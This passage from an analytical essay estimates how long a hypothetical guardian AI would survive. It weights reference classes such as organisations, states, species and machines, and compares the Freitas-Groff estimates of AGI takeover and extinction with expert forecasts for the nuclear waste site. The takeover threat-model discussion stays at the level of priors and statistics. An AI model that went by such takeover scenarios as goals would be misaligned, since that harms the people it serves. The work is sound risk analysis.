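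Whether those intermediate rates are credible depends on the assumption that the group's members are exchangeable. This means the forecaster knows nothing, apart from their records, that distinguishes one member from another, so shuffling their labels would not change the forecaster's expectations. The assumption is reasonable for pumps of one design in similar plants.

Exchangeability is hard to defend for a guardian, which differs from all four classes in ways the forecaster already knows about. It would mean that swapping the labels "guardian" and "whale" made no difference to the forecaster. The four classes also aren't a random sample, because people chose them for being different from one another, and even a fair sample of four rates would be too small to show much about the shape of a population. An engineer with a new pump design can adjust for the known differences and then treat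 the pumps as exchangeable, but the size of the adjustment for a guardian is uncertain.

### If none of the classes is right

Bayesian model averaging assigns each model a probability of being the right one and averages the models' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. For the four classes, it again gives 20%. As evidence arrives, the models that predicted it gain weight.

The method assumes that exactly one model on the list is right, and it can give badly wrong estimates if none is. Suppose a coin lands heads 40% of the time, but the only models on the list put the chance at 10% and 90%. After thousands of tosses, nearly all the weight will be on 10%, because it is closer to the true rate. The forecaster will then be very confident in a prediction that is a quarter of the true rate.

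Bayesian model combination deals with this by including blends of the models as well as the models themselves. In the coin example, a blend with 62.5% of its weight on the first model and 37.5% on the second gives exactly 40%, and the forecaster would settle on it after enough tosses. Kristine Monteith and colleagues tested this approach in 2011 and found that it predicted better than ordinary model averaging. An older method called stacking also looks for the best blend. It chooses the weights by cross-validation, whether or not any of the models is true.

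Both methods estimate the right blend from outcomes. There are no outcomes for guardians, so a forecaster can only work out limits. If the guardian's annual failure rate were some fixed blend of the four rates, and the weights in the example were the best guess at that blend, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be between 0.15% and 20%. The chance would be near the top of that range if one class was likely to dominate the blend, and near the bottom if an even mixture was likely. A blended rate also can't fall outside the range of the four classes' rates, but a guardian might be more fragile than any organisation.

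A simpler remedy is to add a fifth entry to the list, for the possibility that the guardian's failure rate resembles none of the four. Suppose the forecaster gives this entry a weight of 0.2 and scales down the other weights. If the unknown failure rate could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion a year, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the guardian's chance of lasting 1,000 years rises from 20% to 31%. If the lowest possible rate is instead 1 in a million a year, the chance rises to 27%.

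For a guardian, averaging the survival probabilities across the classes seems the most defensible method, with a fifth entry for the possibility that all of them are wrong. The classes are rival descriptions of what a guardian would be like, and a forecaster who is unsure which applies should average over them. The fifth entry requires the forecaster to choose a range for a failure rate about which nothing is known, and the further that range extends toward low rates, the safer the guardian looks.

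## How weights have been set in practice

The weights in the four-class example were invented to show how the formulas behave. Two published exercises show how people choose weights, or avoid choosing them, when they need an answer. One estimates the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and the other concerns how long people will keep control of buried nuclear waste.

### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

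*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) would wipe out humanity. The estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Freitas-Groff offers these figures as priors, or starting points that other arguments should move up or down.

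This is a different question from how likely a guardian is to fail, since people could outlive their guardian. It also calls for a different use of the record of species. Someone who compares a guardian to a species wants to know how long the guardian would last, whereas Freitas-Groff wanted to know what happens to other species when a more capable one arrives, which puts humans in the position of the mammoths. Both questions still involve deciding how much weight to give unlike reference classes.

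Freitas-Groff used five reference classes for extinction: species, threats that researchers had already assessed (such as asteroids and biological weapons), earlier inventions that people might have expected to end humanity, accidents involving existing AI, and defects in products such as cars and drugs. Freitas-Groff started with equal weights, reduced them for entries that were different ways of reaching the same estimate, and sometimes adjusted them by intuition. Species received the most weight, followed by known threats. The combined averages fit weights of roughly 53% for species, 38% for known threats and 9% for the other three classes together.

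| Class | Arithmetic mean, 50-year risk | Geometric mean, 50-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Species facing a more capable newcomer | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Accidents involving existing AI | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Product defects | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% |

At those weights, the species class accounts for about 95% of the combined arithmetic mean. Weighting all five classes equally would lower that mean from 3.75% to 2.6% and raise the geometric mean from 0.032% to 0.087%. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean at the original weights lowers the estimate by a factor of more than 100. More extreme weights would have a larger effect than equal weights do. Putting all the weight on the known threats, for example, would give at most 0.005%.

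The class of earlier inventions shows how much can depend on a count. None of these inventions has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff started from an assumption that treats extinction and survival symmetrically and updated it on the record. For n inventions without an extinction, the estimate for the next one is

1 / (2n + 2).

The result is 6% with about seven threatening inventions and 0.6% with about eighty. As Freitas-Groff points out, people can disagree about which inventions would have looked threatening at the time.

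### Choices within the species class

About half of all megafauna species (very large animals, such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived. That would suggest a 50% chance of extinction for a species that meets a more capable one. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging the 50% over all eight species gives 6.25%, and averaging it over all 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

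All three figures use the same extinctions but different denominators, because people can disagree about which animals count as the capable newcomers. The choice of denominator therefore affects the result as a weight would, although it isn't listed as one. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the three figures is 19%, and the geometric mean, which Freitas-Groff calculates from the odds, is 4%.

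The full class has more entries, including forecasts of mammal extinctions and the effect of introduced mammals on island birds. Its arithmetic mean is 6.69% and its geometric mean is 0.524%, nearly 13 times lower. The document's more detailed discussion of the class gives 8.24% and 0.907%, about nine times apart. As with a guardian, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice, because humans, a typical ape and a typical primate are competing descriptions of the newcomer.

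Freitas-Groff also had to decide how quickly AI would act. If it moved at the pace of a biological species, it would accomplish in 50 years almost none of what took humans thousands of years. If its pace depended on how much computation it performed, it could match the whole human record in that time. Freitas-Groff gave the two possibilities equal weight, based on a guess about AI rather than on the record of species. This halved the estimates of how much of the world's resources AI would control after 50 years.

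### Zeros and near-zeros

Freitas-Groff used winsorising, which replaces an extreme value with the next most extreme one, because a single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero. Entries of exactly 1 are replaced in the same way because their odds are infinite.

Nine of the twelve annual estimates in the class of AI accidents were zero. Freitas-Groff made the estimates by fitting curves to the numbers of people killed in past AI incidents and extending the curves to eight billion deaths. Every bell curve gave zero because its tail thins out so quickly. The three nonzero estimates came from a curve with a thicker tail, and ranged from about 1 in 43,000 to 1 in 9,600 a year. None of the curves passed a test of how well it fitted the data, and Freitas-Groff warns readers not to rely on them. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

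An extremely small probability can also pull a geometric mean close to zero. The known threats include a chance of at most 1 in 10^660 a year that the vacuum of space collapses. The summary table lists the minimum for this class as zero, which suggests that winsorising replaced that entry. With equal weights on the sixteen threats, their geometric mean is about 1 in 50 million a year if the entry is replaced and about 1 in 10^48 if it is not. That single entry would have made the combined estimate negligible, even though the class includes bioterrorism and nuclear war. It makes no practical difference to an arithmetic mean, whether or not it is replaced.

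Winsorising the four classes proposed for a guardian could have the odd effect of raising the survival estimate when the designer claimed less reliability. If the designer claimed that a redundant machine could never fail, the rule would replace the machine's rate of zero with the species rate of 1 in a million. The geometric mean of the four rates would then give the guardian a 28% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the designer claimed a rate of 1 in a billion, the rule would leave it unchanged and the chance would be 40%.

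### Why some geometric means are too high

With the same weights, the geometric mean of positive numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean. But in four rows of Freitas-Groff's 50-year results, the figure in the geometric column is larger, for four separate reasons.

For AI accidents, the geometric mean of 0.139% was calculated after replacing the nine zeros with the smallest nonzero estimate, while the arithmetic mean of 0.072% includes them as zeros. Making the same replacement raises the arithmetic mean to 0.159%, so it is no longer below the geometric mean.

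For earlier inventions, Freitas-Groff also calculated an upper bound, the rate of extinction at which there would be only a 1% chance of seeing as many harmless inventions as we have. With this bound, the arithmetic mean is 31.4% and the geometric mean is given as 33.4%, but the 33.4% is odds of 0.334 to 1, or a probability of 25%.

The other two rows concern how much of the world's resources superhuman AI might control. One uses governments and companies as existing examples of agents more capable than a single person, and has an arithmetic mean of 20% and a geometric mean of 29%. This row may be correct, because the geometric mean of the odds can exceed the arithmetic mean of the probabilities when some probabilities are above 50%. The entries behind it include government spending as a share of the US economy, at 44%, and the share of people who are citizens of some state, at 99.9%. The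 odds for citizenship are 999 to 1, which pulls the geometric mean up sharply. With equal weights, the seven entries have an arithmetic mean of 46% and a geometric mean of 60%. Without citizenship, the figures are 37% and 34%, with the geometric mean lower, as is usual.

The last row lists forecasts of the share of the economy that AI will run. Its arithmetic mean of 30.5% must be wrong, because the smallest of the seven forecasts is 52% and a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest value.

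None of this changes the extinction estimate much, because the affected rows either have little weight or relate to the question about resources. The factor of nearly 13 in the species class comes from applying the two formulas to entries as far apart as zero and 67%, and is not an error.

### Guarding nuclear waste for 10,000 years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores radioactive waste from US weapons programmes 655 metres down in a bed of salt. Its planners had to consider what might happen there over 10,000 years. The main worry was that people who had forgotten about the waste would drill or dig into it. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) explains that no experiment can settle what future societies will do, so Sandia National Laboratories turned to sixteen experts in fields such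 as physics, law, sociology and futures research.

The waste site is a closer match for a guardian AI than the risk of extinction from AI is, because its safety partly depends on how long an institution can keep protecting people from a known danger. Guarding the waste is still a much easier job, since the guards only have to keep people away from one site and the waste isn't an adversary trying to escape.

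The experts worked in four teams of four. They visited the site, received training in estimating probabilities, and spent about two months developing their own methods. Specialists then questioned them about their estimates at a second meeting.

The Boston team worked backwards from each way of breaking in to the kind of society that might do it. For drilling, it multiplied the historic rate of 83 boreholes per square mile per 10,000 years by factors for mineral value and for what people still knew about the site. It expected drilling to stop within about 300 years.

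The Southwest team worked forwards through a tree of possibilities. The tree branched first on whether the United States kept political control, then on whether technology advanced, declined, or fell and then recovered. The team gave each branch a probability, multiplied the probabilities along each path, and added up the results for paths that ended in an intrusion. The total was about 8%, and three-quarters of it came from futures in which technology collapsed and recovered, since people might then forget the waste and later regain the ability to drill.

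The Washington A team described four futures, based mainly on how heavily people used natural resources, and estimated for each how long guards and other active controls would last. The Washington B team combined levels of wealth, government control, climate and resource prices, and worked out the chance of each kind of intrusion under each combination.

### How long control would last

Three members of the Washington A team thought that if growth continued much as it had, the chance of active controls still existing would halve every 25 years. The fourth expected it to fall in a straight line from 100% at closure to zero after 2,000 years. After 200 years, the first three would put the chance at 0.4% and the fourth at 90%.

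The last column below gives these estimates as annual failure rates, although the teams did not all ask about the same kind of control. The conversion treats the rate as constant over the period and any loss of control as permanent.

| Source of the estimate | What has to last | Estimate | Annual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington A, three members | Active controls, if growth continues | 0.4% after 200 years | 1 in 36 |
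| Washington A, fourth member | Active controls, if growth continues | 90% after 200 years | 1 in 1,900 |
| Washington B | "Prudent and effective" government control | 80% for the first 200 years | 1 in 900 |
| Southwest | US political control | 0.1% over 10,000 years | 1 in 1,450 |

The three pessimists' rate is close to the historical failure rate for national constitutions, about 1 in 30. The other rates are all lower than the historical rate for empires, about 1 in 300.

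The Southwest team's figure is the most surprising. The team used 0.1% to express how unlikely the United States was to keep control, and Hora and colleagues report that its members had the historical lifespans of governments in mind. But at the empires' failure rate, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 3 in a million billion, so the team's pessimistic figure implies a state nearly five times as durable as the average empire. People probably write 1 in 1,000 when they mean "almost certainly not", and few would think to write a number with fourteen zeros after the decimal point. This hardly affected the Southwest team's total, because the branch where the United States kept control contributed almost nothing to it. But a guardian estimate is about the chance of lasting protection, so rounding tiny chances up to 0.1% could determine the answer.

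Washington B gave a 33% chance of prudent and effective government control in the period from 200 to 10,000 years after closure. If control had a 1 in 900 chance of failing each year and never resumed, its chance of lasting the full 10,000 years would be about 1 in 70,000. The higher figure may reflect the possibility that a later government could resume control after an earlier one had dropped it. Such interrupted control would still protect buried waste well, since the waste can sit unguarded for a century without anyone digging it up. But a guardian's failure is permanent by definition, and even a short gap in protection might allow an engineered plague.

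One assumption about control greatly changed the forecast of the fourth member of the Washington A team. He first estimated a 7% chance of an intrusion within 10,000 years. When he worked through the four futures assuming there were no active controls, his answers implied 70%. The figures calculated for his colleagues, who expected controls to vanish quickly anyway, were 37% to 40%. He also thought that keeping control for so long would seriously harm people, possibly by eroding their rights, which is a common objection to a guardian AI too.

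A simple average of the four members' estimates gives controls a 23% chance of surviving for two centuries, and almost all of that comes from the fourth member's estimate. Nobody can score the weights until a century after the site closes. If growth continues and controls are still in place then, that will be strong evidence in the fourth member's favour, because he gave that outcome a 95% chance and the others gave it 6%.

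### Estimates that resist averaging

The four teams also differed widely on how likely people were to break into the waste by accident. The table shows their estimated probabilities of at least one intrusion over 10,000 years, for the activities that are closest to comparable.

| Team | Activity | Probability of one or more intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Drilling for oil and gas | 3.7% |
| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 6.9% |
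| Washington A | Exploring for and extracting resources | 20.2% |
| Washington B | Drilling for oil and gas | 1.0% |

The highest is about 20 times the lowest. Members of a single team could disagree even more. Three of the Boston experts gave estimates for wells that inject waste underground, and the resulting probabilities were 1.1%, 29% and 82%. Hora and colleagues trusted these less than the team's other estimates because the experts sent them by letter without giving reasons.

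The teams' estimates differ partly because they counted different things. The Boston team put the chance of at least one intrusion involving a dam at 99%, but a dam near the site would not be expected to release any waste. It also put the chance of a disturbance from expanding the store at 49%, but that wouldn't be an accident. Averaging these figures with the drilling figures would produce a number with no clear meaning.

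Hora and colleagues chose not to combine the teams' probabilities because the teams had defined intrusions differently. They also did not add the rates for different activities, since a borehole and a dam would do very different amounts of harm. They considered the discussions of government control and the list of possible intrusions perhaps the most valuable part of the work, and called the analysis "incomplete" and said it would remain so.

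Averaging within a team was less of a problem because its members had agreed on what they were estimating. The Southwest experts first gave overall estimates by intuition, then calculated them from the branches of the tree. The intuitive estimates averaged 9.4% and the calculated ones 8.5%. The experts had already drawn the tree and tried out numbers on it before giving their intuitive estimates, so the similar averages show that they were consistent but not that their estimates were accurate.

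The guardian's reference classes also differ in what counts as a death. Before weighting their failure rates, a forecaster has to decide how much of each rate corresponds to a permanent loss of protection, because otherwise the weighted average would combine rates for different kinds of events.

### No credit after a century

Safety rules can avoid the need for weights by limiting how much anyone may rely on an uncertain protection. Draft US rules for the waste site, which Hora and colleagues reproduce, required its operators to keep active controls for as long as practicable. But any assessment of whether the waste would stay isolated had to assume that those controls would end within 100 years of disposal.

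The rule required a store that would work without guards after 100 years, but it didn't predict that they would leave then. The members of the Washington A team put the chance of controls surviving at 100 years at 6% or 95%, and a regulator who accepted either figure would still have had reason to impose the requirement. The rules also required several kinds of barrier, both natural and engineered, along with permanent markers and records. Any protection from guards after the first century would be additional.

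A similar rule for a guardian would give it no credit after a fixed date, however low its claimed failure rate. People would have until then to develop other protections. Goertzel's plan for an AI nanny that hands over power within 200 years also sets a time limit. The rule is little help for a guardian that has to protect people for a million years, because there may be no equivalent of the salt bed. If people could build a protection that worked just as well without the guardian, they wouldn't need the guardian for so long.

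### What tests of weighting have found

Researchers have tested ways of weighting past cases on questions whose answers they could look up. In a 2007 study by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, experts predicted the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Experts who used only their judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than guessing. Others followed a procedure called structured analogies. They listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator then derived a forecast from the ratings, and these forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

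That last condition is hard to meet for a guardian AI. Many people have direct experience of organisations, but no one has seen how an organisation's record carries over to a superhuman AI. The experts in the study also had to choose between a few possible decisions, and a method that works for such choices may still be unable to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

In 2012 Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer tested a related idea on film revenues, weighting past films by how similar people judged them to be to a new one. This is a sensible alternative to relying on the one or two films that come to mind. It works because films are all the same kind of thing and their revenues are on record, so a forecaster can check whether films that people call similar earn similar amounts. However, nobody can check whether a system that seems similar to a guardian AI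 fails at a similar rate.

Other research suggests that choosing weights carefully may be wasted effort. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies of problems such as predicting students' grades from their test scores and earlier marks. Formulas that weighted every predictor equally beat expert judges, and on new cases they often did about as well as formulas whose weights had been fitted to data. Unlike fitted weights, equal weights can't overfit the data. People who combine economic forecasts have also often found a plain average hard to beat.

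Giving equal weight to organisations, states, species and redundant machines would raise a guardian's estimated chance of lasting 1,000 years from 20% to 50%, if the forecaster averages the survival probabilities. But the estimate then depends on which classes are listed and how they are divided. Adding single hard drives as a fifth class lowers it to 40%, and counting companies and constitutions as separate kinds of organisation lowers it again, to 33%. Freitas-Groff's practice of cutting the weights of overlapping classes is meant to prevent this, but someone still has to decide which classes overlap, such as whether companies and constitutions should count as one class or two.

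Dawes's clues also tended to agree with each other. Students with high test scores usually have good marks too, so moving some weight from one clue to the other barely changes the prediction. The guardian's classes disagree sharply, with species and machines implying a chance of lasting 1,000 years near 1 and the other classes implying a chance near 0. The weighted average is therefore almost exactly the combined weight of species and machines, so the choice of weights almost entirely determines the estimate.

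There are no guardian AIs to test those weights on. A forecaster could test them on something else, such as how long new companies last, but that would only favor the reference classes that resemble companies.

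## Why the most durable class dominates over long periods

Over 1,000 years, the four-class example gives a guardian about a 20% chance of survival, almost exactly the combined weight of species and machines. Over longer periods, the less durable classes contribute less and less, until nearly all the remaining chance of survival comes from the class with the lowest failure rate. This happens if the classes are rival hypotheses, meaning that the guardian has one constant failure rate that matches the rate of one class, but the forecaster doesn't know which. If the classes instead describe parts of the guardian that must all keep working, the least durable part determines the result.

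### How the effective failure rate falls

Call the classes' failure rates r₁, r₂ and so on, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on. If the first class is right, the chance of lasting t years is exp(−r₁t). Averaging over the classes gives

S(t) = w₁ exp(−r₁t) + w₂ exp(−r₂t) + …

The effective failure rate, R(t), is the chance of failing in the next year for a guardian that has lasted t years, when nobody knows which class is right. It is the probability of failing in that year divided by the probability of getting that far:

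R(t) = [w₁r₁ exp(−r₁t) + w₂r₂ exp(−r₂t) + …] / S(t).

This is still an average of the classes' rates, but each rate now counts in proportion to w exp(−rt), the part of the survival probability that its class supplies. At the start, these shares are just the weights. As time passes, the classes with high rates lose their shares. The ratio of any class's share to that of the most durable class is

(w / w_min) × exp(−(r − r_min)t),

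where r_min is the lowest rate and w_min is its weight. Since r is larger than r_min, the ratio shrinks towards zero however large w is. The effective rate therefore falls towards the lowest rate that has any weight at all.

| Age of guardian | Survival probability | Effective annual failure rate | Share from organisations and states | Share from species | Share from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
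| 0 | 100% | 1 in 154 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 200 years | 38% | 1 in 308 | 47% | 40% | 13% |
| 1,000 years | 20% | 1 in 19,000 | 1% | 74% | 25% |
| 10,000 years | 20% | 1 in 1.3 million | practically nil | 75% | 25% |
| 1 million years | 10.5% | 1 in 1.9 million | practically nil | 52% | 48% |
| 10 million years | 5.0% | 1 in 880 million | practically nil | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The survival probability hardly changes between 1,000 and 10,000 years, because a guardian as fragile as an organisation or a state would almost certainly have failed already, while one as durable as a species would still have faced little risk. After about 1.1 million years, the machine class replaces the species class as the largest contributor to the survival probability.

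A low effective rate doesn't imply a good chance of survival. Suppose the forecaster is almost certain that the guardian is like an organisation, and gives the machine class a weight of only 1 in a million. After about 1,400 years, the machine class would account for half of the survival probability, but the total would be about 2 in a million.

### The million-year estimate

In the example, the guardian has a 10.5% chance of lasting a million years. Species account for 5.5 percentage points of this and the machine accounts for 5.0. Averaging the four annual rates before projecting would give a probability with more than 2,800 zeros after the decimal point.

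The next table changes the machine's weight and scales the other three to fit.

| Weight on the machine | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 1 million years | 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 5.8% | 0.0007% |
| 0.025 | 18% | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.10 | 24% | 15.2% | 9.9% |

Halving or doubling the weight on the most durable class has a modest effect on the chance of survival over 1,000 years. Over 10 million years, the chance of survival nearly equals that weight, so halving or doubling the weight roughly halves or doubles the chance.

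The machine's exact failure rate matters much less. If the designer claims a rate of 1 in a billion a year but the true rate is a hundred times higher, at 1 in 10 million, the million-year estimate falls only from 10.5% to 10.0%. If the designer claims 1 in a trillion instead, the estimate stays at 10.5%. Once the rate is far below 1 in a million a year, the guardian will almost certainly last a million years, so lowering the rate further can't add much. The rates for organisations and states don't matter over this period. The estimate is the same to many decimal places whether companies fail at 1 in 17 a year or 1 in 215.

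This is a problem because the classes that dominate the estimate have the weakest evidence. Daepp and colleagues had records of more than 26,000 companies, but those records affect the million-year estimate only by changing how much weight the other classes get. Half the estimate comes from the machine's rate, which nobody has observed, and the other half comes from species, which have a real record but are a poor match for a guardian.

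The chance of lasting t years is roughly the probability that the annual failure rate is below about 1/t. A million-year forecast therefore depends on how likely the guardian's true rate is to be below about 1 in a million. Over that period, a weight of 0.05 makes up nearly half of the forecast, even though it may look like a cautious allowance for an unlikely possibility.

### Aircraft, investments and stored food

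Frank Proschan described this effect in 1963, in an analysis of air-conditioning failures in a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. His data consisted of 213 intervals between failures. *Generalized Wald-type Tests based on Minimum Density Power Divergence Estimators* (2014) explains that their purpose was to find the pattern for all the planes pooled together, which would help with maintenance schedules and spare parts. In the pooled data, equipment that had run for longer since its last repair seemed less likely to fail. Proschan's explanation was that each plane had a roughly constant failure rate, but some planes had higher rates than others. The planes with high rates produced most of the short intervals, so the long intervals came mainly from the reliable planes.

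Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, fitted newer models to the same data and agreed on both points. Lindqvist estimated that the standard deviation of the planes' failure rates was about a third of their average. With that much variation, if a randomly chosen plane had run for three times the average interval without a failure, its effective rate would be about a quarter below average. The guardian's effective rate falls much further because its four rates differ by a factor of up to 10 million. Lindqvist also found that failures became slightly more frequent as the planes got older, even though the pooled intervals made the equipment appear to improve.

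Economists use a discount rate to convert future benefits into present value. At a rate r, a dollar in t years is worth exp(−rt) dollars now, which is the same formula as survival at a constant failure rate. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) considers how to discount when the future rate is unknown. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. At 1%, $1,000 in a century is worth $368 today, and at 7% it is worth less than a dollar. The average is $184, which corresponds to a single rate of about 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give only $18.

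Weitzman's central point is that people should average the discount factors, exp(−rt), and not the rates. He proved that the effective discount rate then tends to the lowest possible one. He also derived how quickly it falls if each possible rate is constant:

rate of change of R(t) = −(variance of the rates, using the current shares).

The variance measures how far the rates that are still plausible differ from their average. It is never negative, so the effective rate can't rise, and it stops falling only when a single rate is left. For the guardian, the formula gives a fall of about a quarter of 1% in the first year. The argument has also affected policy, and Freeman, Groom and Pizer report that the UK and France have adopted discount rates that decline over time.

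Peter Sozou's 1998 version is closer to the guardian, because it concerns the risk of loss. An animal that stores food may find that another has raided it, and it doesn't know how likely that is. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out Sozou's result. If the possible loss rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are likelier than high ones, the chance that the food is still there after time t is

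S(t) = 1 / (1 + kt).

A forecaster could use this smooth curve for a guardian instead of four separate classes. With the same average failure rate as the example, 1 in 154 a year, the curve gives a 13% chance of lasting 1,000 years, compared with 20% from the four classes. But it gives only a 0.015% chance of lasting a million years, compared with 10.5%, because it puts only about 0.015% of its probability on rates of 1 in a million a year or less, where the four classes put 20%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the guardian's average failure rate, and roughly on its chance of lasting 1,000 years, yet differ by a factor of nearly 700 on its chance of lasting a million.

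### Why the guardian isn't getting safer

A guardian with a constant failure rate is no safer in year 10,000 than in year one. The effective rate falls because the high-rate hypotheses have become unlikely, since a fragile guardian would probably have failed by then. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the example of a radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life. The longer an atom goes without decaying, the longer we should expect it to last, although nothing about the atom has changed. Ord calls this an evidential increase in robustness, with "no causal increase".

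The same sorting can happen in a population. Amer and Long (2026) point out in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* that if several models of hard drive each have a different constant failure rate, the pooled fleet will appear to suffer from early failures. Testing every new drive for a month to weed out bad ones would leave each surviving drive no safer than before, so an engineer would do better to stop buying the worst models.

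Proschan could distinguish sorting from improvement because the equipment on each plane failed many times. Lindqvist notes that separating a system's own failure rate from the general pattern requires either repeated failures of one system or several systems that share the same rate. A guardian can fail at most once because its failure is permanent, and a single long-lived guardian would look the same whether it had become more robust or had been robust from the start.

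The later fall in the effective rate gives no extra reassurance to someone deciding today whether to build a guardian, because the 10.5% estimate already includes it. That estimate covers both the fragile guardians that fail in the first few centuries and the durable ones that remain.

### When every part has to hold

The three classes may all apply at once. A guardian could be a redundant machine run by an institution inside a state, and it might need all three to keep working. It would then fail when the first of them fails, so if they fail independently, the forecaster adds their rates, just as for separate kinds of failure. The unweighted total is again about 1.5% a year, or an average life of 67 years. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 3 in 10 million, compared with 20% when the classes were treated as rival hypotheses.

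Two-thirds of the total failure rate comes from the institution and one-third from the state. Making the institution perfect would raise the chance of lasting 1,000 years to only 0.67%, because the state could still fail.

Amer and Long warn that this kind of calculation assumes independence. The drive records list one failure per drive without its mechanism, so they can't confirm that assumption. For a guardian, it is probably wrong, since the collapse of a state may also end its institutions. Adding the rates would then count some failures twice. But the guardian still can't outlast its weakest part, so its chance of lasting 1,000 years couldn't exceed the institution's 0.0045%.

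### Telling the two cases apart

One way to decide whether a part is necessary is to imagine it gone and ask whether the protection would continue. If the guardian would carry on after the institution that runs it dissolved, the institution isn't necessary. The record of organisations might still be a guide to the guardian's durability, but only as one hypothesis among several. If the guardian would stop for good, the institution's failure rate belongs in the sum.

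But if people could replace a failed institution without a dangerous gap 99 times out of 100, only one failure in 100 would end the protection, so the institution's contribution to the risk would fall from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 10,000. The state would then become the weakest part. A forecaster who uses the historical failure rate of organisations without adjusting it is assuming that nobody ever replaces them.

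The forecaster may also not know whether the guardian will depend on human institutions. These are rival hypotheses, so the forecaster should average the two answers. If both are equally likely, the chance of lasting a million years is half of 10.5% plus half of practically zero, or about 5.3%. Nearly all of that chance again comes from the more durable case, so the estimate now depends on how likely the guardian is to be independent of human institutions.

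Some risks would apply whichever class was right. For example, suppose there is a further 1 in 100,000 chance each year that an overwhelming rival appears. This rate has to be added to every hypothesis, which multiplies the million-year survival probability by exp(−10). The estimate falls from 10.5% to about 1 in 210,000. Ord notes more generally that if the failure rate is certain to be above some minimum, the effective rate eventually stops falling. A forecaster who uses a very low rate therefore has to believe that no such shared risk exists, or that it is equally low.

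### Rates that change over time

If failure rates vary with age, the class whose yearly rates add up most slowly dominates in the long run, and it may not be the class that starts with the lowest rate. Suppose the machine's rate begins at 1 in a billion a year but doubles every 10,000 years as its design becomes outdated. The machine would more likely than not fail within 160,000 years. It would then add nothing to the million-year estimate, which would drop to the 5.5% from species.

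The pooled failure rate can fall even when most of the possibilities involve ageing. In *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) considered a population in which 95% of units had a failure rate that rose with the square of their age and 5% had a low, constant rate. The pooled rate rose at first, then began to fall when about a tenth of the ageing units were left. Ord shows that even if every possible rate rises as a power of age, uncertainty about the size of the rate can make the effective rate fall in the long run, provided that rates arbitrarily close to zero are possible. The effect disappears if every rate grows exponentially, as human death rates do in later life.

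Rates that vary at random lower the estimated chance of long-run survival more. The 10.5% figure is based on the assumption that a guardian which starts out as durable as a species stays that way for a million years. If people instead rebuild it once, after 500,000 years, and the new version's durability is drawn at random from the same four classes, the chance of lasting the full million years falls to 2%. If they rebuild it every 100,000 years, with a new draw each time, the chance is about 1 in 20 million.

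Weitzman recognised this limit, writing that if interest rates tend to return slowly to a long-run average, his result holds for the "far-distant" centuries but fails for the "far-far-distant" millennia. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) examined two centuries of American interest rates and found that the data couldn't distinguish a model in which rates wander indefinitely from one in which they return to an average. A guardian's million years would be 5,000 times as long as that record.

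A real and lasting improvement would have the opposite effect. If a guardian began with an organisation's failure rate of 1 in 100 a year, and that rate fell by 1% every year for ever, its yearly risks would add up to about 1 over all future time, giving it a 37% chance of never failing. That small annual improvement would raise the million-year survival estimate more than all the weight given to species and machines.

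Amer and Long found such a trend hard to establish, even with records of 504,624 drives. For one Seagate model, different assumptions about ageing and future trends gave similar chances of surviving five years (90% to 94%), but the chances of surviving fifteen years ranged from 52% to 79%. Only 2% of the operating time in their data came from drives more than eight years old. In the most optimistic version, the whole fleet's failure rate keeps falling by about 13% a year, which implies that a drive of that model has about a 74% chance of never failing. Amer and Long treat this version as a test of the assumptions, not a forecast.

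A slower kind of improvement wouldn't be enough. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) reports Gus Hamilton's finding that AI agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. For a typical agent, the failure rate dropped by about 60% with each tenfold increase in time. Some of this drop may be due to selection, since an agent far into a task is probably working on one that suits it. But even if a guardian had an even chance of lasting 200 years and really did improve at that pace, its chance of lasting a million years would be practically nil. At the faster pace Hamilton estimated for people, it would be about 1 in 11 million.

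When a guardian needs all its parts to keep working, improvement helps only if it reaches every part. If the failure rates of the institution and the state both fell by 1% a year forever, their total future risk would be about 1.5, and the guardian would have a 22% chance of surviving indefinitely (ignoring the machine's tiny rate). If the institution improved and the state did not, the guardian would almost certainly fail within a couple of thousand years.

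## Adjusting for how a guardian differs, and for error in the adjustment

The estimates so far use each class's failure rate unchanged, although a guardian would differ from every member of every class. A forecaster can try to correct for this by splitting each rate by cause of failure, removing the causes that a guardian would lack and adding any that only a guardian would have. The result combines an outside view with an inside view. The inside view can be badly wrong, so the forecaster also needs to allow for errors in it.

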